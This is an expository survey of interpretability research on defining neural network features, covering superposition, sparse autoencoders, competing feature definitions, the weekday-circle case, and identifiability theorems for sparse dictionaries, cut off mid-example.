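# Shared Definitions and Ground-Truth Benchmarks for Neural Network Features

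## Features, dictionaries and what ground truth means

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output by studying the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers usually describe these numbers in terms of "features", loosely meaning parts of the network's internal state that stand for something, such as a colour, a language or a famous person, but they disagree about a more exact definition. They also have no list of correct features to check their findings against, because training sets the network's internal workings and nobody writes down what they are.

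That makes results hard to compare. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues described units inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, as responding to deception (recounted in Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). Suppose a second laboratory studies a smaller model and also reports a "deception feature". Each laboratory can show texts on which its feature is strong, and that turning the feature up changes what its model writes, but each chose its own texts and its own way of judging the change. If one model holds 8,000 numbers per layer and the other 2,000, the two features lie in different spaces, so nobody can directly measure the difference between them. The only thing the features clearly share is a name, which was chosen after somebody had looked at examples.

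### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. A list of 2,000 numbers is a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow of length one, also written as 2,000 numbers. One reads an activation along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

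A neuron is the direction that corresponds to a single entry in the list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word for layers where something in the architecture makes the entries special, such as a function that acts on each number separately. A common example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Other parts of a network have no special entries. One example is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output. One could in principle rotate all the activations there and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the network would compute the same thing with different numbers in every entry.

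In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program binary, the activations to the contents of memory, and the features to variables. Someone reverse-engineering the program has to work out where each variable begins and ends in memory, and then what it represents. Two laboratories can disagree at either step, by dividing the activations into different features or by describing the same features differently.

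Dividing a network's activity into variables would be easy if each neuron held one variable. Some do, particularly in image models, where Elhage and colleagues point to neurons that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A simple rotation can cause this. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with its own neuron, and rotate them together by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but no information is lost because the rotation can be reversed. Such a rotation doesn't affect a search for directions, though it does affect a search for individual neurons.

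Behind the search for directions stands the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network encodes concepts as directions that add together. For an input x with activation h(x),

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + ρ₃(x)·w₃ + …

where each ρ measures how far the input has some property and each w is the fixed direction for that property. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words, supply the stock example: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". The hypothesis leaves open how the network computes a property. Working out whether a text is sarcastic may take many nonlinear steps; the claim is only that the result then goes into the activation as an amount along an arrow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find evidence on both sides and treat the hypothesis as an approximation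 that holds in some settings. Days of the week are an awkward case. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found them in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

### Three features in a plane

A space has room for only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than that by letting their directions overlap. A plane is enough to see how this could work. Put three arrows of length one in it, 120 degrees apart:

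w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the other two are off, the activation is (1, 0). Reading it along w₁ correctly gives 1, but reading it along w₂ or w₃ gives −0.5, although both of those features are off. Researchers call these false readings interference. A threshold at zero removes them because they are negative, leaving 1, 0, 0. The same holds at any positive strength, so two numbers can represent three features without error as long as no two are active together.

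With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The threshold still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. With all three on, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when all three are off, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, meaning features that are each off most of the time.

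Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, four features shared the plane as two opposed pairs, and at 90% all five shared it as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon overlap positively, by about 0.31, so a threshold at zero is no longer enough and the network has to subtract a constant first. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, since polysemantic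 neurons can arise in other ways.

If the hypothesis is right, whether a model "has" a feature depends partly on how one reads it. Shi and colleagues analyze an example with two independent features that point in opposite directions along a single line, each active with probability p. The best linear readout captures half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout captures 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. One laboratory using a linear readout could therefore report that a feature is faint, while another using a ReLU readout recovers it almost perfectly from the same activations.

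### Sparse autoencoders

In these toy networks the researchers chose the features. In a trained language model both the directions and the strengths are unknown, and the usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on a large stock of activations from the first. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give its general form, which in lighter notation runs as follows for an activation a:

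encoder: f = σ(E(a − b) + c)

decoder: â = Df + b

loss: ‖a − â‖² + λS(f) + αA

The encoder subtracts a constant list b from the activation a, takes readings along the rows of the matrix E, shifts them by c, and applies σ, which is a ReLU or a similar function. Together, c and σ act as the threshold did in the plane. The encoder's output, f, is usually much longer than a and consists mostly of zeros. Its entries are the latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds everything up to get â, a reconstruction of the activation. The columns of D make up the dictionary.

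The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the activation and its copy. The second penalizes activity among the latents, measured by S and weighted by λ, and the optional third keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. In the classic version, S is the sum of the latents' absolute values. Counting the active latents would be more direct, but small adjustments don't change the count, so it gives training no useful gradient. Halving every latent and doubling every column of D would halve the penalty without changing the copy, so researchers usually hold the columns at length one, as Barez and colleagues explain. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

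Training produces directions, which are columns of numbers without names. To name one, a person or a language model reads the texts on which its latent is strongest and writes a short description, such as "deception".

Barez and colleagues call SAEs a standard tool for extracting features, and SAEs are popular for practical reasons. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, needs labelled examples of a concept chosen beforehand, whereas an SAE yields candidate features that nobody had thought to look for. Its dictionary can hold more directions than the layer has dimensions, as superposition requires. Its encoder works in one step, while older dictionary methods solved a new optimisation problem for every activation. Researchers can also download trained SAEs, including more than 400 for Google's Gemma 2 models in the Gemma Scope release. However, supervised detectors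 beat SAE latents at detecting concepts known in advance in a comparison over 500 concepts that Shi and colleagues review.

Calling latents "features" can lead people to miscount features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fire, and the Gemma Scope paper warns that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. The loss does not measure meaning or what the network does with a direction, so an SAE can reach a low loss with a dictionary that does not match the network's own units.

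### Circuits and interchange interventions

A direction that tracks a concept may still play no part in what the network does. Claiming that the network uses the direction requires a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's computation that is thought to produce a given behaviour. The circuit's nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

One way to test such a claim is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that a certain direction in a middle layer holds the sum of the first two. She runs the network on 2, 3, 4 and then on 6, 1, 5. She then repeats the first run, but replaces the value along that direction with the value from the second run, which should represent 7. If she is right, the network returns 7 + 4 = 11 instead of 9. If it still returns 9, the direction does not do what she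 thought. She replaces only the value along that direction because copying everything from the second run would produce 12, that run's own answer, whether or not she was right.

Researchers use the same approach on real models. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues patched an activation from one prompt into another in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and tested whether editing a handful of SAE latents could reproduce the effect. Success in this test shows that the latents give control over the behaviour, but not that they are the units the network itself uses.

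### Three kinds of ground truth

To check a feature-finding method, researchers need ground truth, an answer they know independently of the method. They get it in three ways, each suited to a different question.

In artificial data, the true feature directions are known, and so is when each feature fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, decide at random which features fire and how strongly, and add up the directions to make artificial activations. They can then check whether a column of an SAE's dictionary points along a true direction and, separately, whether the latent fires when the true feature does. No network computed these activations, and the linear representation hypothesis holds in them by construction. They therefore offer the benchmark as a lower bound, since a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model, but success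 does not guarantee that it will.

The ground truth can be a known algorithm when researchers build a network, or train one under constraints, to carry out a procedure they chose. They then know the correct circuit and the correct outcome of interchange interventions, so they can test whether a method finds the steps of the computation. How well the result transfers depends on how closely the network resembles one trained without a prescribed algorithm.

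Known facts about the inputs are the weakest kind of ground truth and the easiest to get for trained models. For example, a transformer trained on transcripts of chess games receives only moves, but researchers can replay the moves to find which piece stands on which square, then check latents against the board. But these facts describe chess, not the network. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of such facts can include properties the model encodes poorly and omit features it has.

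The same survey separates six levels of claim about a feature:

- something can read the property from the activations better than a guess that ignores them;
- a stated class of decoder reads it to a stated accuracy;
- the method has recovered the direction itself;
- a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour;
- intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route;
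- the whole account predicts the results of new interventions.

Facts about inputs bear mainly on the first two levels, known directions on the third, and a planted algorithm on the last two. For deception in a commercial language model, only facts about inputs are available, and they come from people labeling texts as deceptive. Those labels are much less exact than the position of a knight on a chessboard.

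### What an ontology has to supply

Ground truth shows whether a method is right about one system. The two laboratories are asking about two systems, so they also need an ontology, which is an agreed account of what kinds of things there are, when two of them count as the same, and how they relate.

"Deception feature" could refer to a latent, a direction, a set of directions spanning a plane, or the concept of deception, which people have whether or not any network does. If one laboratory means an SAE latent and another means a direction fitted to labelled examples, comparing their results requires a rule for mapping one to the other.

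An ontology also needs identity conditions, which are rules for when two features count as the same. Within one layer of one model, researchers can compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, but they have to choose a cut-off. That angle is undefined between models of different widths. Researchers could instead run both models over the same texts and compare where the features fire, or turn each feature up and compare what happens to the output. These tests can disagree. For example, two features might fire on the same stories about liars even though only one of them makes its model lie when turned up. The identity conditions have to specify which test decides and which differences are harmless, such as the order in which a dictionary lists its latents.

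Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build relations between features into their artificial data. "Golden retriever" is a child of "dog", which is a child of "animal", and a child feature can fire only when its parent does. "Dog" and "bird" cannot fire together. The laboratories have no agreed hierarchy like this for deception. One may have a single latent for it, while the other, with a larger dictionary, has separate latents for telling lies, withholding information and reading about a con man. If lying and withholding are both children of deception, the two inventories may agree and differ only in how finely they divide it. Reading about a con man is harder to classify because a model can do it without deceiving anyone. A laboratory that counts it as deception is making a different claim from one that does not.

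## Competing definitions of a feature

Two laboratories must agree on what kind of thing a feature is before they can place "deception" and "lying" in one hierarchy. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four things that interpretability researchers call a "feature": a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. All four are inside a network, where a researcher can intervene on them. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, instead tries to recover the hidden factors that produced the data, which lie outside the network. Joshi and colleagues think this range of usage reflects a genuine disagreement about the right level at which to analyse networks.

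### Properties of the input

Many people define features as properties they can name. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), for example, defines them as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. This definition suits most of the questions people ask about models, such as whether a model represents deception, Arabic, or a knight on a certain square, because people can collect examples of a nameable property and test for it.

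The drawback is that the list of features then depends on human vocabulary. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times may rely on a counter that corresponds to nothing in its input or output. Someone looking only for properties of the input would miss the counter. A network may also keep track of such internal quantities. Names also vary in how specific they are, and this definition gives no way to decide whether a network that separates breeds of dog has one dog feature, a feature for each breed, or both.

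Elhage and colleagues considered a definition that doesn't depend on whether people have a word for the feature. On this definition, a feature is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. This fits well with superposition because a property can count as a feature of a small network even if it has no neuron of its own there. For example, the five features that shared a plane in their small networks could each have had its own neuron in a larger one.

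The bigger network in this definition is hypothetical. Existing large language models still have many polysemantic neurons, so a "large enough" network would have to be larger than these. A bigger network may also learn things that the small one never did, in which case its neurons would be a poor guide to the small one. The definition also assumes that the world is already divided into properties, and that a network with spare capacity gives each of them a single neuron.

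### Parts of the network

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. Researchers like directions because they can measure along them, add to them and remove them. There is also plenty of evidence that networks use them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found directions for the pieces on an Othello board, the truth of a statement and the longitude of a place.

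But a space contains infinitely many directions, so the definition depends on the phrase "correspond to interpretable concepts", and a direction can correspond to a concept more or less closely. Joshi and colleagues drop the phrase and define a feature as a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. They treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. This definition is simpler, but it gives every network infinitely many features, nearly all of them meaningless. Even a meaningful direction may capture only part of how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Pushing a model's activations along one direction can make it refuse or comply with requests, but the model may encode refusal across several layers and components, so that direction need not be the only representation of refusal or a complete one.

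Other researchers use "feature" to mean an SAE latent, which is a unit in the SAE's large hidden layer. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explicitly adopts this definition. One advantage is that two people with the same SAE can look up latent 4,127 and know they are looking at the same thing. They may still disagree about what to call a latent, since the one in the paper's title fires on both coffee and coffins.

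However, a latent is part of the SAE, and the model may work in different units. Suppose a model represents pictures by colour and shape, and each of three colours and three shapes adds a vector of length one, at right angles to the others. Six latents are enough to reconstruct every activation, with two active for each picture. A larger dictionary could reconstruct the activations equally well with nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The classic SAE penalizes the sum of the latents' values, so the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for "red" and "circle" together but √2, or about 1.41, for the single combined latent. Training therefore favours the nine latents, even if every later layer of the model uses colour and shape separately. A second SAE trained on the same activations also may not contain the same latents.

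In that example, it seems natural to say that the model has six features because it computes with six. On this view, features are computational primitives, meaning the variables in the network's algorithm or, equivalently, the nodes of its circuits. Olah's comparison with a compiled program suggests the same view. This definition covers the loop counter. It would also offer more than the others, because an account in terms of the real variables should predict what the network does on untried inputs.

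Primitives are hard to find, though, even in very small networks, and a network may not run one clean algorithm. In one small network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, researchers checked every possible input and concluded that a certain layer multiplies pairs of sine and cosine values, but they did not know how. One of them later guessed that the layer did this by approximating squares, and later work found that it approximates an integral. Whether the primitive is the multiplication or the pieces of the integral depends on how detailed an explanation one wants. Engels and colleagues add that networks trained on this task combine their inputs in at least two ways, known as the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms, so one cannot tell from the task alone which variables to expect.

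Barez and colleagues define a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. The definition does not require a particular geometry, so the structure can be a direction, a plane or a curved surface. The causal requirement excludes patterns that merely accompany a concept such as deception, which is an advantage over definitions that rest on correlation.

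The definition has no rule for telling features apart. If a line passes both tests, so does any plane that contains it, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the line. Barez and colleagues warn that a structure that passes may be one of several for the same concept. They also define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, but they introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. Taken literally, the second statement excludes the loop counter again.

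### Vehicle and content

These definitions don't all compete, because some describe what carries information in a network and others describe what that information is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls these the vehicle and the content, a standard distinction in philosophy. A vehicle might be a neuron or a direction, and its content might be the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Similarly, the word "rain" is a vehicle, and its content is a kind of weather.

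Some definitions identify a feature with a content, the property represented, and others with a vehicle, the structure in the network that represents it. Nameable properties are contents. So are the properties to which a large network would devote a neuron, although this definition picks them out by an imagined vehicle, the neuron. Directions, subspaces and latents are vehicles. Barez and colleagues define a vehicle by its content, and people who look for primitives select vehicles by their role in the computation.

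People who argue over whether features are linear can misunderstand each other because some mean a feature's content and others mean its vehicle. A property such as sarcasm is complex, but that complexity belongs to the content, and the linear representation hypothesis is about vehicles. Similarly, when two laboratories say they found the same deception feature, they could mean that both models represent deception, which is a claim about content, or that both represent it in the same way, which is a claim about vehicles. The claim about vehicles is much harder to establish, and the claim about content can be true without it.

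Separating the two also exposes a question that a label tends to hide. What makes it the case that a vehicle represents cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things? Williams and colleagues list several candidates, including the vehicle's relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples and to other vehicles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions from the philosopher Harding. Take a pattern of activations that supposedly represents Arabic:

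- the pattern carries information about whether the text is in Arabic, so that a probe can read it;
- the model uses this information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the relevant task;
- the pattern can misrepresent, so that copying it into a run on a French text makes the model more likely to treat the French as Arabic.

The last condition matters because a pattern that could never be wrong would be hard to tell from a mere side effect of the input. A thermometer, for example, represents the temperature partly because its reading can be wrong.

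A vehicle's content may be an object, a property, or a whole proposition, such as that the house is on fire. Believing that proposition is very different from intending to make it true. The label "deception" names only a property, so the latent could help to represent either a fact about somebody in the text or an intention of the model's own.

### Counting the days of the week

Engels and colleagues found a circle of weekdays that counts as a different number of features under different definitions. They grouped an SAE's latents by how closely their directions align, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open language model, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the seven days in calendar order.

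Number the days from Monday = 0. In an idealised version of the circle, day d lies at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

which puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Reading along the first axis gives 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so that axis cannot tell them apart, and neither axis corresponds to anything with a name. Together they identify the day. Going forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees.

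Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to some of the inputs. A feature counts as multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they are roughly independent, and dog breeds fail because a mention of one breed usually isn't a mention of another. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so they scored each group on how nearly it met them. The weekday group ranked ninth out of 1,000 in GPT-2.

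They then tested whether models compute with the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer did. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

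How many weekday features are there?

| Definition | What counts as a feature here | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nameable property | "Day of the week", or each named day | One or seven |
| Neuron in a large enough network | Probably each day, though nobody can check | Seven, at a guess |
| Direction | The two axes of the plane in which the circle lies | Two |
| SAE latent | Every latent in the weekday group | Depends on the dictionary |
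| Computational primitive | The day, held as a position on the circle | One, if the model computes with the circle |
| Structure that predicts a concept and affects its expression (Barez and colleagues) | The circle, or each of the seven clusters on it | One or seven |

Even the count of two directions is uncertain. If each direction has to correspond to an interpretable concept, neither axis qualifies, and the natural candidates are the seven arrows from the centre to the days. The number of SAE latents can vary because many sets of latents cover the same circle. Latents cannot be negative, so at least three are needed to reach every point on a circle around the origin. With seven, each day can have its own latent and only one needs to be active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Engels and colleagues predicted from this reasoning that an SAE would cover such a circle with many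 latents, and they took the result as a reason to doubt that single latents are the right units for understanding a model's computation.

More recent experiments help assess whether the days of the week are one feature or seven. If the circle were a single continuous variable, the points between Monday and Tuesday should be meaningful. Engels and colleagues saw a hint of this, since "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

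The shifts also had almost no effect on the model. When Gupta and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day, the hour it predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. On prompts that were ambiguous between two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle and did not fill the arc between the days. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

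This result favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. It is compatible with the earlier interventions, which swapped one named day for another. Engels and colleagues also tried positions all over the plane, but they recorded only which day the model ranked highest, and seven states would give much the same picture as a continuous ring. The result weakens the case for counting one feature, because Engels and colleagues had pointed out that a continuous circle would score better on their test. However, the days of the week are a discrete set, so they may be an unusually easy case for finding separate states. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later, and caution that researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks the activations a model uses. They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026) for the finding that a model can arrange a cyclic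 concept in a circle without using the circle to compute. In such cases, the count of one in the row for primitives would not hold either.

### Is there one true list?

Whether any of these counts is correct depends on whether a network has a correct list of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, and they base this on the fact that networks generalise. A network trained on randomised data may memorise its examples, but it never learns to handle new ones. A network that does handle new inputs must have learned some regularity, which must exist somewhere in its internal computation. They call the idealised account of this computation the network's "ur-explanation". Features are the variables in this account, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could detect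 them.

On this view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Matching its outputs isn't enough. A table with 49 entries could reproduce all of Mistral's answers about weekdays, including the mistakes, but it would misdescribe how the model gets them if the model in fact rotates a circle.

Joshi and colleagues give a real example from BERT, an early language model. A simple classifier can read parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but when other researchers removed the information that such classifiers rely on, BERT's predictions hardly suffered. The classifier is useful, but the evidence doesn't show that BERT uses parts of speech. Someone who thinks explanations only need to be useful would have trouble saying what is wrong with claiming that it does.

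Faithfulness alone does not determine a list of features. Two axes, seven clusters and one circle can all describe the same activations, and the unanalyzed network matches its own activations perfectly without explaining anything. Requiring a compressed account that people can understand narrows the choice, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the choice then depends on who is asking and why. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can work with a coarser account than someone who wants to guarantee its behaviour. Anyone who trains an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear, and choosing the TopK design adds the assumption that weakly active features rarely matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

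Williams and colleagues reject the search for what they call the One True Decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the correct one. The firing of a neuron can be a single step in one explanation and a complex mechanism of ion channels in another. If there is no single correct level of detail, it is not a defect for a larger dictionary to split one latent into several, though interpretability researchers often treat it as one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and expect different purposes to favour different decompositions.

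The coloured shapes show both the strength of this position and its limits. One can describe that model with six features, with nine, or with one entry for every picture it has ever processed, and all three descriptions give the right answers on those pictures. The nine-part description helps someone checking the model for errors, who can test nine cases instead of thousands of pictures. But the choice is not just a matter of taste, because one can use the six-feature description, but not the catalogue of pictures, to predict what the model will do with a blue triangle if it has never been shown one.

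It is also unclear whether everything a network knows takes the form of a feature. A chess program might rank one move above another because it has searched 200 moves ahead. It stores the ranking somewhere, but the reasons for it are spread over the whole search rather than held in any one part of the program. A network might likewise move its knights correctly without storing the rule anywhere. It is an open question how much of what language models do is like this. The answer matters for one proposal for making models safe, which is to list all of a model's features and check that none of them is dangerous. A model could pass this check and still behave dangerously if nothing on the list corresponds to the behaviour.

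The realists have the stronger argument about computation, because interventions can show that an account of what a network does is wrong. Their case for a single correct list of features is much weaker. Joshi and colleagues offer a way to be a realist about computation without accepting that there is such a list. Cartesian and polar coordinates give different numbers for the same point, but neither system is more correct, because both describe the same geometry. Features may be similar, in which case the evidence would determine the structure that all adequate descriptions share but leave the choice of description open. Uniqueness theorems establish how much choice remains under given assumptions.

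### What would serve as ground truth

Different definitions of "feature" need different kinds of ground truth, and researchers already have suitable kinds for three of them. They can use known facts about inputs for nameable properties, artificial activations for directions, and a planted algorithm for computational primitives. Ground truth is hardest to get for the large-network definition. Researchers could train ever larger networks on the same data and look for neurons that keep reappearing, but no finite series would prove what a large enough network would do.

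If "feature" just means an SAE latent, the SAE's weights are already a complete record of the features, so no separate ground truth is needed. It then makes no sense to ask whether the SAE has found the true features, and only the labels can be wrong.

Applying Barez and colleagues' definition requires labels for the concept and the results of interventions, both of which are at least partly available for trained models. This evidence can confirm that a structure is a feature of the concept, but not that it is the only one. Instead of a master list, Williams and colleagues could use a record of interventions with known outcomes to compare any decompositions.

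The choice of definition affects scores. Suppose researchers plant a weekday circle in a network, and a method for finding features returns seven latents, one for each day. The method has found every feature if the features are the named days, but it has split one feature into seven if the feature is position on the circle. A benchmark has to specify which definition it uses before anyone can interpret the score.

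## When a network's features can be uniquely identified in theory

How many descriptions of a network remain possible depends on the evidence that researchers collect and on what they assume. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to phrase their claims in these terms, which means stating three things:

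- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question;
- the intervention class, which is the set of changes the researcher may make to the model;
- the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the resulting evidence cannot tell apart.

An equivalence class of dictionaries can harmlessly include the same directions in a different order or with different lengths, but not a dictionary with different directions.

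Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how one layer's activations affect how often a model refuses requests, but she only records the activations. They predict refusals very well. They may cause the refusals, or an earlier layer may encode something that drives both. More recordings of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but replacing the activations can, because refusals should change only if the activations cause them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

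Training an SAE shows that a sparse dictionary reconstructs the training activations well, but not that the dictionary is unique. Proving uniqueness requires further assumptions, which mathematicians worked out for sparse coding, an older method that describes data as sums of a few directions.

### The sparse-coding theorem

Suppose every activation is a weighted sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of m. The list of weights is called a k-sparse code. If the dictionary is known, each activation has only one k-sparse code when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that their weighted sum is zero only if all the weights are zero. If two codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give weights on at most 2k directions whose weighted sum is zero. Those weights must all be zero, so the two codes are the same.

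The three arrows in a plane from the first section meet this condition for k = 1, because no two lie on the same line. They fail it for k = 2, which requires four independent directions, because a plane has at most two. In a layer of 2,000 numbers, the condition can hold for k up to 1,000, and almost any choice of directions meets it.

In a trained model, the dictionary is unknown too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same condition still suffices, given enough varied samples. Any dictionary of m directions that reproduces every sample with at most k active directions must match the original, up to order and scale.

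The proof is short for k = 1. Each sample lies along one true direction, so a rival dictionary with m columns must place exactly one along each of the m true directions. For k = 2, the last section's model of pictures by colour and shape serves as an example. If the strengths vary, red circles spread over one plane and red squares over another, and the two planes meet along the line for "red". A rival dictionary has too few columns to give every plane its own pair, so it must place them on the lines where planes meet, which are the original directions. This argument fails if the strengths never vary, because all red circles then share a single activation and one combined latent can reproduce it.

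Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random samples of each possible combination of k directions are enough to identify the directions uniquely. With ten directions and k = 2, there are 45 combinations, so 135 samples are enough. With 16,384 directions and k = 20, there are about 10⁶⁶ combinations, far more than any text collection could cover. Fewer samples may also be enough.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that far fewer combinations can suffice. Their theorem requires each direction to be the only one common to all the combinations that contain it. For example, if nine directions are arranged in a three-by-three square and only whole rows and whole columns fire together, there are six combinations instead of the 84 possible combinations of three, but each direction is still the only one shared by its row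 and column. The theorem also allows for noise, with an error in the recovered directions that grows in proportion to the noise, and for a dictionary that is too large. In the square, each extra dictionary element can reduce the number of directions guaranteed to be recovered by one. For large dictionaries, the theorem still requires an enormous number of samples.

### Which assumptions language models may break

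Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how many are active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a uniqueness result that holds when the number of features is unknown, even if there are more features than dimensions. However, the result identifies only the smallest set of features that fits, and it assumes a limit on how many are active at once.

The activations may also not be sums of independent directions. The directions for the seven days of the week, which lie on a circle, satisfy the condition if each text is about only one day. If two days can be active together, the condition requires four independent directions, but the plane of the circle has at most two.

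Even where the theorem applies, an SAE may not find the solution. The theorem is about codes that reproduce the data, however they were found, while an SAE computes its codes in a single step and leaves some error. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features in the limit where each is almost always off, if the SAE has enough latents and the features' directions do not overlap positively. In that limit, nearly every input has at most one active feature, which is the easy case of k = 1.

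Because researchers can't compare an SAE with a language model's true features, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability as agreement between independent training runs on unlimited data. The runs must agree in both the dictionary and the codes, up to the order and sign of the directions. The paper calls this a prerequisite for recovering the true features, since two runs that disagree substantially cannot both be right.

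They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents. For example, if a dictionary contains "animal", "dog" and a direction halfway between them, one encoder can represent a dog as animal plus dog, while another uses the halfway direction alone.

To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues require that combining directions roughly preserves lengths. For a code z and a dictionary D,

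(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where a small δ means that the directions are close to right angles. Checking every possible combination would take too long, so they check only pairs of combinations that occur in the data. They prove that the codes are then nearly unique, if the combinations are varied enough. One thing they rule out is two directions that always fire together. They also require that any direction can be the only one that two inputs share. "Dog" can never meet this requirement if every dog is also an animal, since two inputs about dogs always share "animal" as well. It fails Garfinkle and Hillar's condition for the same reason.

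### Why sparsity hides the parent feature

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* what an SAE does with such a hierarchy. Suppose "animal" is the direction e₁ = (1, 0) and "dog" is the direction e₂ = (0, 1), both at strength 1. A cat has no feature of its own here, so it produces the activation (1, 0), while a dog produces (1, 1).

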